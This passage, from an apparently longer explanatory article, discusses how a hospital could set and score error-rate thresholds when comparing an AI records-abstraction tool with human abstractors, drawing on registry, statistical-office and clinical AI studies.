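Kappa still measures agreement, not accuracy, and it depends on how common each answer is. The overall error rate can also be low when a test misses many true cases, if most patients don't have the condition. In the FDA's example, the new test is wrong about 3.6% of all patients but misses seven of the 51 who have the condition (13.7%). For a rare complication, the hospital should compare how many true cases the abstractors and the AI each miss, as well as their overall error rates.

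### Writing the counting rules

The most common correct answer on a registry form is often a blank. In the newborn study's first training case, only 64 of 317 fields had values, so an abstractor who submitted an empty form would have been right on 80% of the fields. The error rate can therefore differ severalfold depending on which fields are counted.

| Data | Errors | Errors per 10,000 fields, broad count | Errors per 10,000 fields, narrow count |
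|---|---|---|---|
| The Society for Clinical Data Management's two vendors | 10 | 1 (default fields included) | 2 (default fields left out) |
| Newborn study, first training case | 208 | 95 (all fields) | 471 (filled fields) |
| Newborn study, second training case | 355 | 162 (all fields) | 725 (filled fields) |
| Newborn study, checks on real cases | 573 | about 120 (all fields) | 304 (filled fields) |

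The two vendors' rates in *Measuring Data Quality* differ only because one vendor counted the default fields. If a hospital counted default fields in its quality reports but not in its test of the AI, an AI as accurate as the abstractors would appear to make twice as many errors.

The choice can also determine who passes. Trainees in the newborn study could make up to eight errors across the two training cases, and 16 of the 69 exceeded that. Eight errors is 2.5% of the 316 fields ECHO's trainers had allowed for, but 5.9% of the 135 fields that had values, which is over the study's limit of 4.93%.

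There are arguments for and against counting blank fields in the error rate. Leaving a field blank when the record contains no answer is part of the job, and an AI might invent a value instead, so the test should include these fields. But they are mostly easy, and counting them can hide poor performance on the rest. The hospital should probably report one error rate for fields that ought to have a value and another for fields that ought to be blank. The reference standard should determine which fields are which, because otherwise the difficult fields an AI skipped would be left out of the first rate.

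The rules for counting errors need the same care. If an abstractor enters the wrong date of birth, the patient's age will also be wrong, and the system may copy the date onto 20 other pages. Depending on the rule, that could count as one error, two, or more than 20. Some studies accept a date that is a few days out, while others require an exact match. Garza and colleagues suspect that researchers tend to choose rules that count more fields and fewer errors.

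Someone also has to decide which differences count as errors. If Garza and colleagues had counted all 2,394 differences between abstractors in the newborn study, rather than only the first abstractor's 573 mistakes, the error rate for filled fields would have been 12.7% instead of 3.0%. During training, ECHO also excused differences caused by ambiguities in the guide. That seems fair to the abstractors, as long as the hospital excuses the AI on the same grounds.

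Even after the hospital decides which errors and fields to count, the rate depends on how it averages the results. In the newborn study, the error rate for filled fields was 3.04% by simple count, 2.87% after adjusting for errors that cluster together, and 2.57% when Garza and colleagues pooled the sites' rates. These differences are small compared with the others, but they could matter if the AI's error rate is close to the abstractors' rate.

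### Scoring both sides

For coded fields, software can compare each answer with the reference standard. A person has to judge free text and borderline cases, and may be stricter or more lenient with the AI if they know which answers it wrote. Removing the names may not be enough, because wording or date format can identify the AI's answers. The hospital should put both sets of answers into the same format before they are judged.

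Sometimes the AI or an abstractor will answer that the record is unclear. Leaving those fields out of the error rate would favor whichever side avoided more of the hard ones. For unclear results from a medical test, the FDA suggests calculating the test's performance twice, once counting them all as positive and once counting them all as negative. A hospital could count the unclear answers first as errors and then as correct. If the AI passes only on the second count, the decision depends on who will resolve those fields in practice and how well they do it.

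The hospital also has to test the version of the AI it would use, with its final instructions. If anyone used a patient's record to adjust those instructions, the hospital should leave that record out of the sample, because the AI will probably do better on it than on new patients' records.

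## Setting the threshold

Suppose the hospital finds that its abstractors get 6% of fields wrong and the AI gets 4% wrong. Whether the AI passes depends on the acceptance threshold, the highest error rate the hospital will accept. The table shows three common ways to set it, where $e$ is the AI's error rate and $h$ is the abstractors'.

| Threshold | The AI passes if |
|---|---|
| Parity with people | $e \le h$ |
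| Parity plus a margin $\delta$ | $e \le h+\delta$ |
| An absolute limit $L$, whatever people achieve | $e \le L$ |

### Parity

A hospital that requires an AI to match its abstractors' error rate knows that its overall error rate won't rise, and it doesn't have to decide how accurate a registry needs to be. But the abstractors' work may not have been good enough in the first place, in which case an AI that matches it won't be either.

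Parity also gives each hospital its own threshold, even though they all send their data to the same registry. An analyst at the registry could mistake a difference caused by errors for a difference between patients.

Parity is a demanding threshold when the present process is already very good. *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2021), a report from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, describes trials of machine learning at eight statistical organisations. Mexico's statistics institute already had a rule-based program, backed up by manual coding, that was more than 95% accurate. The institute's machine learning model reached 87.7% on economic activity and 83.1% on occupation, and it remained a proof of concept. The comparison is a little unfair to the model because people helped the old program.

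### Parity plus a margin

A non-inferiority margin, fixed in advance, is how much worse than people the AI may do and still pass. If the abstractors' error rate is 6% and the margin is one percentage point, the threshold is 7%. One reason to allow a margin is that no sample can show that two error rates are exactly equal. Another is that the AI may save enough time or money to be worth a few more errors.

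If the hospital fills in 100,000 fields a year, a margin of one percentage point allows 1,000 extra wrong fields. If the abstractors use the time they save to find and correct more than 1,000 errors, the registry ends up with better data than before. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics automated the coding of injury reports, its staff similarly had more time to review the codes and to contact companies whose responses they needed, according to Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019). The bureau didn't need a margin, since its software was more accurate than its staff. If a hospital cuts the abstractors' hours instead, it has to decide whether the money saved is worth 1,000 extra errors a year.

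Any particular margin is hard to justify, and a vendor will prefer a wide one. The same margin can be small for one job and large for another. A margin of one percentage point would allow a sixth more errors than abstractors make at a 6% error rate, but more than four times as many as people make in single data entry, where the pooled rate is 0.29%. For very accurate work, it makes more sense to state the margin as a proportion of the human error rate.

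Margins can also add up. Suppose the hospital replaces its AI every year and accepts each new version if its error rate is no more than one point above the last version's. Starting from 6%, the error rate could reach 11% after five replacements, even though each one passed. To prevent this, the hospital should compare every version with the abstractors' original rate. After a few years it may have no abstractors left to measure, so it needs to keep the test records and the abstractors' answers to them.

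A hospital can also require the AI to have an error rate lower than people's by a set amount. That would make sense if switching is expensive, or if patients would forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's.

### A limit that depends on the use of the data

An absolute limit is based on how people will use the data. The usual test, from the Institute of Medicine's definition in *Measuring Data Quality*, is whether the data support the same conclusions as error-free data would.

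For a simple use, the limit follows from arithmetic. Suppose a registry records whether each patient had a certain complication, and a share $p$ of patients really did. Whoever fills in the field misses a share $m$ of the real complications and wrongly records one for a share $f$ of the other patients. The registry will then report a complication rate of

$$p(1-m)+(1-p)f$$

If two hospitals have true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the same $m$ and $f$, the reported gap between them is

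$$(p_1-p_2)(1-m-f)$$

The table shows the results when $m$ and $f$ are equal, so that both are the same as the error rate on the field.

| Error rate on the field | Reported rate if the true rate is 5% | Reported gap if the true rates are 10% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0 points |
| 1% | 5.9% | 4.9 points |
| 3% | 7.7% | 4.7 points |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |

An error rate of 5% nearly doubles the reported complication rate, because so many healthy patients can be wrongly recorded as having complications. But it reduces the reported difference between the hospitals' complication rates by only a tenth.

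Suppose the registry investigates any hospital that reports a rate above 7%. A hospital with a true rate of 5% would report more than 7% once the error rate on the field passed about 2.2%, so the limit for this use is about 220 errors per 10,000 fields. A researcher who only wants to compare hospitals, and doesn't mind if the measured differences between them shrink by a tenth, could accept 500.

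The direction of the errors matters too. If an AI missed a fifth of the complications and invented none, it would get only 1% of fields wrong, but the reported complication rate would fall from 5% to 4%. People make such omissions too. *Automated Clinical Coding* (2022), a review of software that turns patients' records into standard diagnosis codes, mentions under-coding for around 20% of common conditions in Scotland.

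Most uses are too complicated for a formula, but a hospital can still apply the Institute of Medicine's test to a sample. It would run its usual analysis on both the reference standard and the AI's answers, then check whether the results would lead anyone to a different conclusion. *Measuring Data Quality* recommends a similar exercise, which it calls impact analysis. However, a small sample will reveal only large effects.

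Absolute limits are hard to set mainly because a registry has hundreds of fields and many users, some of whom don't yet know what questions they will ask. Few organisations will work out a limit for every use of every field. They are more likely to pick a round number, which may have little to do with how errors affect anyone's conclusions.

### Existing limits on human work

US federal regulations and guidelines set no minimum quality for clinical trial data, so each organisation chooses its own. *Measuring Data Quality* lists some popular levels, with stricter ones for critical fields, where an error could change a conclusion or harm someone. CIBMTR, a research organisation that collects data on blood and marrow transplants, also has a limit for the data transplant centres send it, which applies to the fields essential for analysing patients' outcomes. The table also includes the limit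 from the study of newborns in opioid withdrawal.

| Limit | Fields covered | Errors allowed per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Popular levels in clinical trials | All | 50 |
| | Critical | 0 to 10 |
| | Others | 20 to 100 |
| CIBMTR audit | Critical | 300 |
| Newborn study | Abstracted fields | 493 |

The error limits commonly used in trials apply to the step from a completed form to the database, which is mostly data entry. People usually meet the overall limit of 50 errors per 10,000 fields, since the pooled rates are 29 for single entry and 14 for double entry. But this check misses errors made when abstracting patients' records onto the form, so a trial could report 14 errors per 10,000 fields while several hundred per 10,000 differ from the records.

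Error rates in human abstraction often exceed even the more generous limits. The pooled rate of 657 per 10,000 is more than twice what CIBMTR allows, although it covers all kinds of fields and abstractors may take more care over critical ones. The newborn study's rate for filled fields would meet CIBMTR's limit under one averaging method (257 per 10,000) and narrowly exceed it under the other (304).

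Clinical coding is a related job with similar results. *Automated Clinical Coding* reports that human coders in the UK are about 83% accurate on average, or about 1,700 wrong codes per 10,000, with individual studies ranging from 50% to 98%. Even in Scotland, where the review calls accuracy very high, a 2019–2020 assessment found that coders chose the correct full four-digit code for the patient's main condition 88.8% of the time.

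Cancer registries have detailed standards, but these mostly cover other kinds of quality. The North American Association of Central Cancer Registries (NAACCR) certifies registries as gold or silver. The table gives the main criteria for 2022 cases, taken from NAACCR's *Summary of Data Quality Criteria and Standards* (2024).

| Criterion | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 95% | 90% |
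| Passing automatic edit checks | 100% | 97% |
| Cases known only from a death certificate | 3% or less | 5% or less |
| Sex, age or county missing | 2% or less | 3% or less |
| Race missing | 3% or less | 5% or less |

None of these criteria directly measures how often a value differs from the patient's record. An AI that guessed a plausible age whenever it couldn't find one would improve the registry's score for missing data. So a hospital can't use the gold standard as its limit on abstraction errors, but it should check that the AI's output wouldn't cause the registry to lose its certificate.

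A threshold also needs a consequence for work that misses it. At CIBMTR, a centre can pass, pass with required corrective action, or fail with required corrective action. In *Paper Survey Data Entry*, a guide from the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action, a separate team retypes a random sample of the questionnaires. If the original team's data appear to have more errors than the project's threshold allows, the project first checks whether the mistakes are in the retyped sample instead. If they aren't, the original team usually enters the faulty batch again.

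The guide advises putting re-entry terms into any contract with an outside company, and warns that a company may abandon the job if re-entry makes it unprofitable. A hospital buying an AI tool could likewise specify in its contract who pays for correcting the data if the error rate exceeds the limit.

### When parity and a limit disagree

People often exceed the stated limits, so an AI can pass a test of parity with them and still fail an absolute limit. Where people are very accurate, an AI can meet the absolute limit but fail on parity. The table uses made-up error rates, a one-point margin and CIBMTR's limit of 3%.

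| Abstractors' error rate | AI's error rate | Parity | Parity plus one point | Limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 2% | 2.5% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 1% | 2.5% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 2.5% | 3.3% | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Statistical offices' decisions have differed in the same way. In UNECE's summary, Serbia's statistical office had software that assigned economic activity codes with 75% accuracy, but kept it as a proof of concept while trying to get above 90%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics was already using software whose accuracy ranged from 69.8% to 91.9%, depending on the type of code, because it did better than the bureau's staff.

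A 90% bar would have ruled out the bureau's software for four of its six types of code. The bureau's staff fell short of 90% on all six, so the bar would have left the work with people who made more errors. UNECE gives no accuracy figure for Serbia's human coders, and the Serbian software may already have been more accurate than they were.

The hospital should probably use an absolute limit to decide whether the data are good enough for a particular purpose, and parity to decide who should produce them. In the first row of the table, the AI should replace the abstractors, but nobody should use the data for a purpose that needs an error rate below 3% until someone has checked and corrected them. In the third row, the AI's data are good enough, and the hospital has to decide whether the savings justify more than twice as many errors.

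### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared software with its staff

The bureau's injury survey is one of the best-documented cases of an organisation accepting automated work because people did it worse. For each injury, an employer supplies a job title and a few short answers. In one case, a registered nurse strained her lower back catching a patient who had slipped. The bureau gives a case like this up to six codes, the last for any secondary source of the injury.

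*OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024), a presentation by a data scientist at the bureau, reports that manual coding took a lot of time and staff, and that coders in different regions were inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency was unavoidable. Measure points out that the occupation system has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics, and neither is obviously right for someone whose job title is "firefighter/paramedic".

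The first software used logistic regression, a statistical method that learns from cases people have already coded. It gives a weight to each word or word fragment and uses the weights to estimate the probability of every possible code. The bureau later trained a neural network, which can also take account of word order. This helps it distinguish a man falling on a car from a car falling on a man.

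Measure compared both with the manual process, including its reviews, on the 1,000 cases that experts had recoded.

| Type of code | Manual process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
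| Secondary source | 79.4% | Not available | 85.0% |

On average, the neural network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process. Measure's later presentation gives figures for the first two columns that differ from these by less than two percentage points.

The logistic regression meets a threshold of parity with manual coding for every code it could assign, but the result is less clear if users need less detail. Many published tables use only the first two digits of a code. At that level, manual coding was right about the event 82.1% of the time and the regression 81.4%. For the source of the injury, the figures were 78.7% and 77.1%. Gaps that small could easily be chance in a sample of 1,000 cases, but someone who needed only the broad categories had no clear reason to prefer the regression on those two codes. The neural network was more accurate than either method on both codes, at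 86.7% and 84.1%.

Rare codes are another complication, because software can score well overall by getting the common ones right. Measure therefore also calculated an F1 score for each code. It combines precision, the share of cases given the code that really belong there, with recall, the share of cases belonging there that received the code:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

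Macro-F1 is an average over all codes that gives a code appearing only two times the same weight as one appearing 200 times. On the event code, the logistic regression beat the manual process by 8.9 points of accuracy but only 1.9 points of macro-F1 (34.1 against 32.2). Most of its advantage was apparently on common events.

### Choosing which cases to automate

Oh says that the bureau at first used the software only to review codes. When the software began to assign them, it did so only above a set probability of being right, and Measure describes how the bureau chose that cut-off:

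1. Pick a probability between 0 and 100%.
2. Use the software's code wherever its estimated probability is above that level, and the human code everywhere else.
3. Score the resulting mixture against the experts' codes.
4. Repeat with other levels and keep the one that gives the best results.

According to UNECE, "best" meant the highest macro-F1 for the human and machine codes together, so the bureau wasn't simply trying to automate as much as possible.

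The mixture can be more accurate than either the software or the staff alone. If the software codes a share $s$ of cases with accuracy $a_1$, and people code the rest with accuracy $a_2$, the overall accuracy is

$$s\,a_1+(1-s)\,a_2$$

Here is an invented example, with totals close to the bureau's real results for occupation codes.

| | Cases above the cut-off (60%) | Cases below it (40%) | All cases |
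|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Staff alone | 77% | 55% | 68% |
| Software above, staff below | 90% | 55% | 76% |

Now suppose the software were right on only 30% of the cases below the cut-off. Its overall accuracy would drop to 66%, below the staff's. But the mixture would still be 76% accurate, because the staff would handle those cases. A hospital that only checked whether the software's overall error rate was no higher than the staff's would reject a tool that could improve its data.

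The method works only if the estimated probabilities are reliable, and Measure reports that the bureau's estimates roughly matched how often the software was right. A hospital that copies the method should choose the cut-off on one sample of records and measure the error rate on another, because the cut-off that scores best on a sample probably does so partly by luck.

### The share automated since 2014

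The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives figures for ten years of the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII).

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Source | Secondary source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2015 | 60% | 42% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 0% | 14% |
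| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 74% | 0% | 59% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 94% | 93% | 95% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

The bureau did not automate the event and source codes, on which the software was least accurate, until 2016. The big increases in 2018 came when the bureau introduced the neural network. In 2021 it switched to a newer kind of network, which had been trained on a large body of general text before the bureau trained it on injury reports.

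The share of occupation codes the bureau automated fell from 90% to 65% in 2020. The bureau doesn't explain the drop, but the most likely cause is COVID-19. The classification had no code for the disease, so cases of it went into a category for other viral diseases. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How COVID-19 is reflected in the SOII data* estimates that private employers reported 390,020 cases in that category in 2020, a third of all the cases that kept someone off work for at least a day. The last published figure for the category, for 2015, was 20 cases, so the software had almost no earlier examples to learn from.

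The size of the drop fits this explanation. If staff had coded that third of cases by hand and the software had kept its 2019 share of the others, the software would have assigned about 60% of occupation codes and 63% of nature codes. The actual figures were 65% and 73%. The large drop in the software's share of occupation codes is odd, since a nurse's job title is no harder to read when the nurse has COVID-19. Perhaps staff coded the whole case by hand once they had opened it.

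The drop in 2023 has a different pattern. The nature code fell from 95% to 72%, and the other four injury codes fell by 8 to 15 points, but occupation rose from 83% to 89%. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*, a new classification of injuries came into use that year. The occupation codes had last changed in 2019. In 2017, Measure had warned that a new classification might force the bureau to return to manual coding until it had enough new examples to train on. This probably happened with some of the codes.

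In the latest year in the bureau's table, software assigned between 72% and 89% of each type of code and people assigned the rest. The bureau has published the survey's 2025 results in the *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses (Annual) News Release*.

The table shows how much the bureau relied on the software, not how accurate it was. The original test used cases from 2011, so it couldn't show how the software would do on a new disease or a new set of codes. According to Measure, the bureau held back a sample of cases and kept reassessing the software as a precaution.

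A model can be much less accurate on new data than on the data used to test it, as an example from price statistics shows. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) cites work by Montbroussous and Monziols on a model that assigned products to spending categories. The model was 97.4% accurate on labelled test data, but on new data from discount shops it correctly coded products that made up only 41.4% of spending. The second figure is weighted by spending, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the model would have passed almost any threshold on the first and failed on the second. A hospital should therefore measure the AI's error rate again whenever the registry changes its form or the hospital starts to see a different kind of patient.

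## Weighting errors by severity

All the thresholds so far count a wrong field as one error, whatever the mistake was. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test of software that records patients' medicines from videos of simulated interviews, shows how different the mistakes can be. The software got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or 213 per 10,000. It recorded the wrong date of birth nine times, and once recorded that a patient who was allergic to prawns had no known allergies.

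### A weighted error score

A hospital can make serious mistakes count for more by sorting errors into severity classes. It gives each class a severity weight, a number saying how much one error in that class counts. If class $k$ has the error rate $r_k$ and the weight $w_k$, the weighted error is

$$W=\sum_k w_k r_k$$

Suppose a minor error has a weight of 1 and a severe error has a weight of 25.

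| Errors per 10,000 fields | Minor | Severe | Total | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractors | 490 | 10 | 500 | 740 |
| AI | 270 | 30 | 300 | 1,020 |

The AI makes 40% fewer errors than the abstractors, but it makes three times as many severe ones and gets a worse score.

With a different weight, the AI could win. If a severe error counts $w$ times as much as a minor one, the abstractors score $490+10w$ and the AI scores $270+30w$. The two are equal when $w$ is 11. More generally, when the AI makes fewer minor errors but more severe ones, the break-even weight is

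$$w^*=\frac{m_h-m_a}{s_a-s_h}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the rates of minor and severe errors, $h$ stands for the human abstractors and $a$ for the AI.

The break-even weight makes the argument easier to settle, because nobody has to defend the number 25. The hospital only has to decide whether a severe error is more than 11 times as bad as a minor one. If the severe errors are missed allergies and the minor ones are misspelt street names, few people would hesitate to say yes. As with the human rate, though, the hospital should choose its weights before it sees the results.

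### Choosing the weights

People who manage clinical trial data mostly rely on their stricter limits for critical fields instead of weights. This takes little work, because someone labels the fields once and nobody has to grade individual mistakes. *Measuring Data Quality* also recommends checking all the critical data instead of a sample, and it accepts that an organisation may decide errors in the other fields aren't worth cleaning up. The drawback is that every error in a field is treated as equally serious. If tumour size is a critical field, an error of one millimetre counts the same as a misplaced decimal point.

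Many researchers who evaluate machine translation use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a system in which a reader marks every error in a translation and labels its type and severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) gives a minor imperfection a weight of 1, an actual mistake in translation or grammar a weight of 5, and a passage too garbled to mark up a weight of 25. Minor punctuation errors get 0.1.

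These weights are less settled than they look, and papers that use MQM disagree even on what it recommends. *Experts, Errors, and Context* gives the recommended weight for a major error as 10. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives it as 5, with 10 for a separate class of critical errors, and *LQM* (2026) gives critical errors a weight of 25. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) rates errors from 1 to 4 and adds up the ratings, so the most severe error counts only four times as much as the least severe.

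Here is how the abstractors and the AI would score with each of these numbers as the weight of a severe error:

| Weight of a severe error | Abstractors | AI | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 530 | 390 | AI |
| 5 | 540 | 420 | AI |
| 10 | 590 | 570 | AI |
| 25 | 740 | 1,020 | Abstractors |

A hospital that borrowed its weights from translation research could accept or reject the same AI depending on which paper it happened to read.

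Some researchers choose the weights that give the most stable rankings. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* compares four sets and favours 1, 5 and 10 for this reason, although it reports a correlation of only 0.27 for them and near 0.05 for each of the others. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models' medical advice on 100 cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists. Its 2026 revision weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24, the lowest weights at which small changes left the ranking of the models almost the same. That stability is useful for ranking models, but it isn't evidence that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm.

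The score also depends on how the formula combines the weights. *LQM* divides the weighted errors by the number of words, so one critical error removes all 100 points from a 25-word translation but only 10 from a 250-word one. If a registry form were scored the same way, hundreds of easy fields would shrink the penalty for a severe error. *MQM-APE* (2024) limits the penalty for any one passage to 25, the weight of a single critical error. If a hospital applied such a limit to each patient's record, a record with five severe errors would score the same as a record with one.

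Manufacturing has an older system that needs no weights. In acceptance sampling, a buyer inspects a random sample from a delivery and accepts or rejects the whole delivery based on the result. Inspectors commonly sort defects into critical, major and minor. The delivery has to meet a separate limit for each class, so nobody has to decide how many paint scratches are as bad as a faulty brake. A critical defect is usually one that could injure somebody, and its limit is often zero.

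The weights are easiest to interpret when they are costs. Suppose a minor error costs $2 on average and a severe one $50. The abstractors' errors then cost $1,480 per 10,000 fields and the AI's cost $2,040. The AI is worth using if it saves more than the difference, $560, in abstractors' time and other expenses. The hospital couldn't make that comparison using only the scores of 740 and 1,020. The $50 is hard to estimate, though, when the error causes an injury, and the hospital may save on wages while someone else bears the cost of the errors.

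### When to cap severe errors

A weighted sum lets an AI make up for severe errors by avoiding minor ones. With a weight of 25, an AI that made no minor errors could make 29 severe errors per 10,000 fields, nearly three times as many as the abstractors, and still have a lower weighted total, 725 against their 740. If those severe errors are missed allergies, spelling every street name correctly does not reduce the harm to the patients.

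The hospital can prevent this with a separate cap on severe errors. However few minor errors the AI makes, it passes only if its rate of severe errors is no higher than a set level, such as the abstractors' own rate. A cap is better when the harm is irreversible or falls on people who gain nothing from the improvement elsewhere. It also helps when the staff can agree on which errors are severe but not on how much worse they are. A weighted sum makes more sense when every error has the same kind of consequence, such as time spent on corrections.

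Caps can give silly results near the limit. If the abstractors make 490 minor and 10 severe errors, an AI that makes no minor errors and 11 severe ones fails a cap of 10 severe errors, though most hospitals would want it. The result also depends on where the hospital draws the line between minor and severe. It's probably best to reserve the cap for a few kinds of mistake that could injure someone or change a registry's conclusions, and to use a weighted sum for the rest.

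An AI that fails the cap may still be useful if its severe errors all occur in a few known fields. The abstractors could keep filling in those fields and leave the rest to the AI. In the example, the combination would make about 10 severe errors and roughly 270 minor ones, for a score of about 520, which is better than either the abstractors or the AI would get alone.

### Severity of AI and human errors on the same work

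Few studies of AI in medicine grade errors by severity. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on summaries of medical text, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most useful comparison for a hospital. The paper covers 100 randomly chosen hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the patient's notes. Two hospital doctors then independently checked the AI's version and the original physician's version against the notes, without knowing which was which. They scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, where 1 meant mild, passing distress or inconvenience and 4 meant possible permanent harm.

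*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar harm scale to compare two newer models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with senior physicians at a Chinese hospital on ward round records for 256 patients with acute poisoning. In the table, harm per document is the number of errors multiplied by the average harm per error.

| | Errors per document | Average harm per error | Harm per document | Potential permanent harm or worse |
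|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries: physicians | 1.82 | 1.34 | 2.4 | 5 errors in 100 summaries |
| Discharge summaries: GPT-4 Turbo | 2.91 | 1.35 | 3.9 | 6 errors in 100 summaries |
| Ward round records: physicians | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.8 | 2 of 256 records |
| Ward round records: GPT-5.1 | 2.31 | 1.35 | 3.1 | 5 of 256 records |
| Ward round records: DeepSeek | 2.56 | 1.38 | 3.5 | 8 of 256 records |

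In both studies, the AI's average error was about as harmful as a physician's, but the AI made more errors, so the potential harm in each document was greater, by about 60% for the discharge summaries. When the doctors rated whole summaries, the average harm score was also higher for the AI's, at 0.84 compared with 0.36 for the physicians'.

In the discharge summaries, GPT-4 Turbo made six errors of the most serious kind and the physicians made five. Ten of the 11 were omissions. On these figures, GPT-4 Turbo does clearly worse than the physicians on a weighted sum but about the same on severe errors alone.

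The physicians wrote the fewest seriously harmful ward round records, but chance could explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues report a P value of .02, which would mean the result was fairly unlikely if all three writers were equally safe. That P value seems to be a mistake, because a chi-squared test on their counts (5, 8 and 2 out of 256 each) gives about .16.

Averages on a scale like this also contain hidden weights. If death scores 7 and brief distress scores 1, a death counts seven times as much as brief distress in the average. That is well below the break-even weight of 11 in the invented example, so an average harm score would have favoured that AI despite its extra severe errors.

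Overall quality ratings are even less informative about severity. Zhu and colleagues' reviewers gave DeepSeek the highest quality score of the three, above the physicians, although it made the most errors and had the largest number of seriously harmful records. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compares 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for both the AI and the physicians, yet both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the AI's, and 3.1% of the AI's were rejected. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers did rate safety separately, giving the AI's notes 4.06 out of 5 and the physicians' notes 4.50.

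Severity grades can also show which kinds of error to work on. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors check notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of mock consultations. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Total | Major | Share that were major |
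|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or unsupported sentences | 191 | 84 | 44% |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 286 | 17% |

Invented sentences were much more likely than omissions to be major errors, but omissions were so common that they still made up most of the major errors. Someone who looked only at the percentage of each type that was major might fix the wrong problem first.

Asgari and colleagues, who work for the medical software company Tortus AI, also argue that the best versions of their AI make fewer errors than people. They cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions in human notes. That average includes both major and minor omissions. By the same count, one of their best versions made 84 omissions in 25 notes, or about 3.4 per note, which is only slightly better than four. Comparing only its 10 major omissions, or 0.4 per note, with the human average would make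 the AI seem ten times better than people.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared AI models with professionals in 44 occupations. Further experts then graded the GPT-5 work that had been judged worse than a professional's. About 3% of their grades were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Another 26% or so rated the work unusable. In 23% of cases, the new grader thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's. Nobody graded the professionals' losing work in this way, so we can't tell whether 3% is high by human standards.

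Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what GPT-5 would save if a professional reviewed its work and redid the task when the result wasn't good enough. They calculate that the average cost of a task would fall from $361 to about $307. This leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as they note, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how much it matters. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of the comparisons, so catastrophic work came up in about 1.8% of tasks or fewer. If the rate were 1.8% and reviewers missed one in ten of these mistakes, the saving would disappear once a missed mistake cost about $30,000 on average, which a single wrong diagnosis could easily exceed.

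AI did better in the medical advice study. In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues had 10 physicians answer 30 of the cases without AI. On a safety score that weighted errors by severity, the best model beat the physicians by 9.7 percentage points, and the physicians beat the weakest models by 19.2. About three quarters of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test.

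The same study shows why it matters whether one counts errors or patients. The worst models made about 40 severe errors in the 100 cases, while an imaginary adviser that only ever offered reassurance made 29, so doing nothing looks safer by that count. But that adviser made at least one severe error in about 29% of cases, and no model did so in more than about 22%. The worst models' severe errors were concentrated in fewer patients.

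### Problems with severity grades

People often disagree about how serious an error is. *Experts, Errors, and Context* leaves out the "critical" class that many versions of MQM include, because its authors expected the line between critical and major errors to be highly subjective. Williams and colleagues note that clinicians differ in how they interpret the steps on their harm scale.

High agreement figures can hide disagreement about severity. In Wu and colleagues' study, specialists rated each possible action on a nine-point scale, and their ratings were "concordant" 95.5% of the time. Three ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant, but for an action that a doctor ought to recommend, 7 means that leaving it out would do mild harm, 8 moderate harm and 9 severe harm. Specialists could therefore be concordant while choosing weights of 1, 8 and 24.

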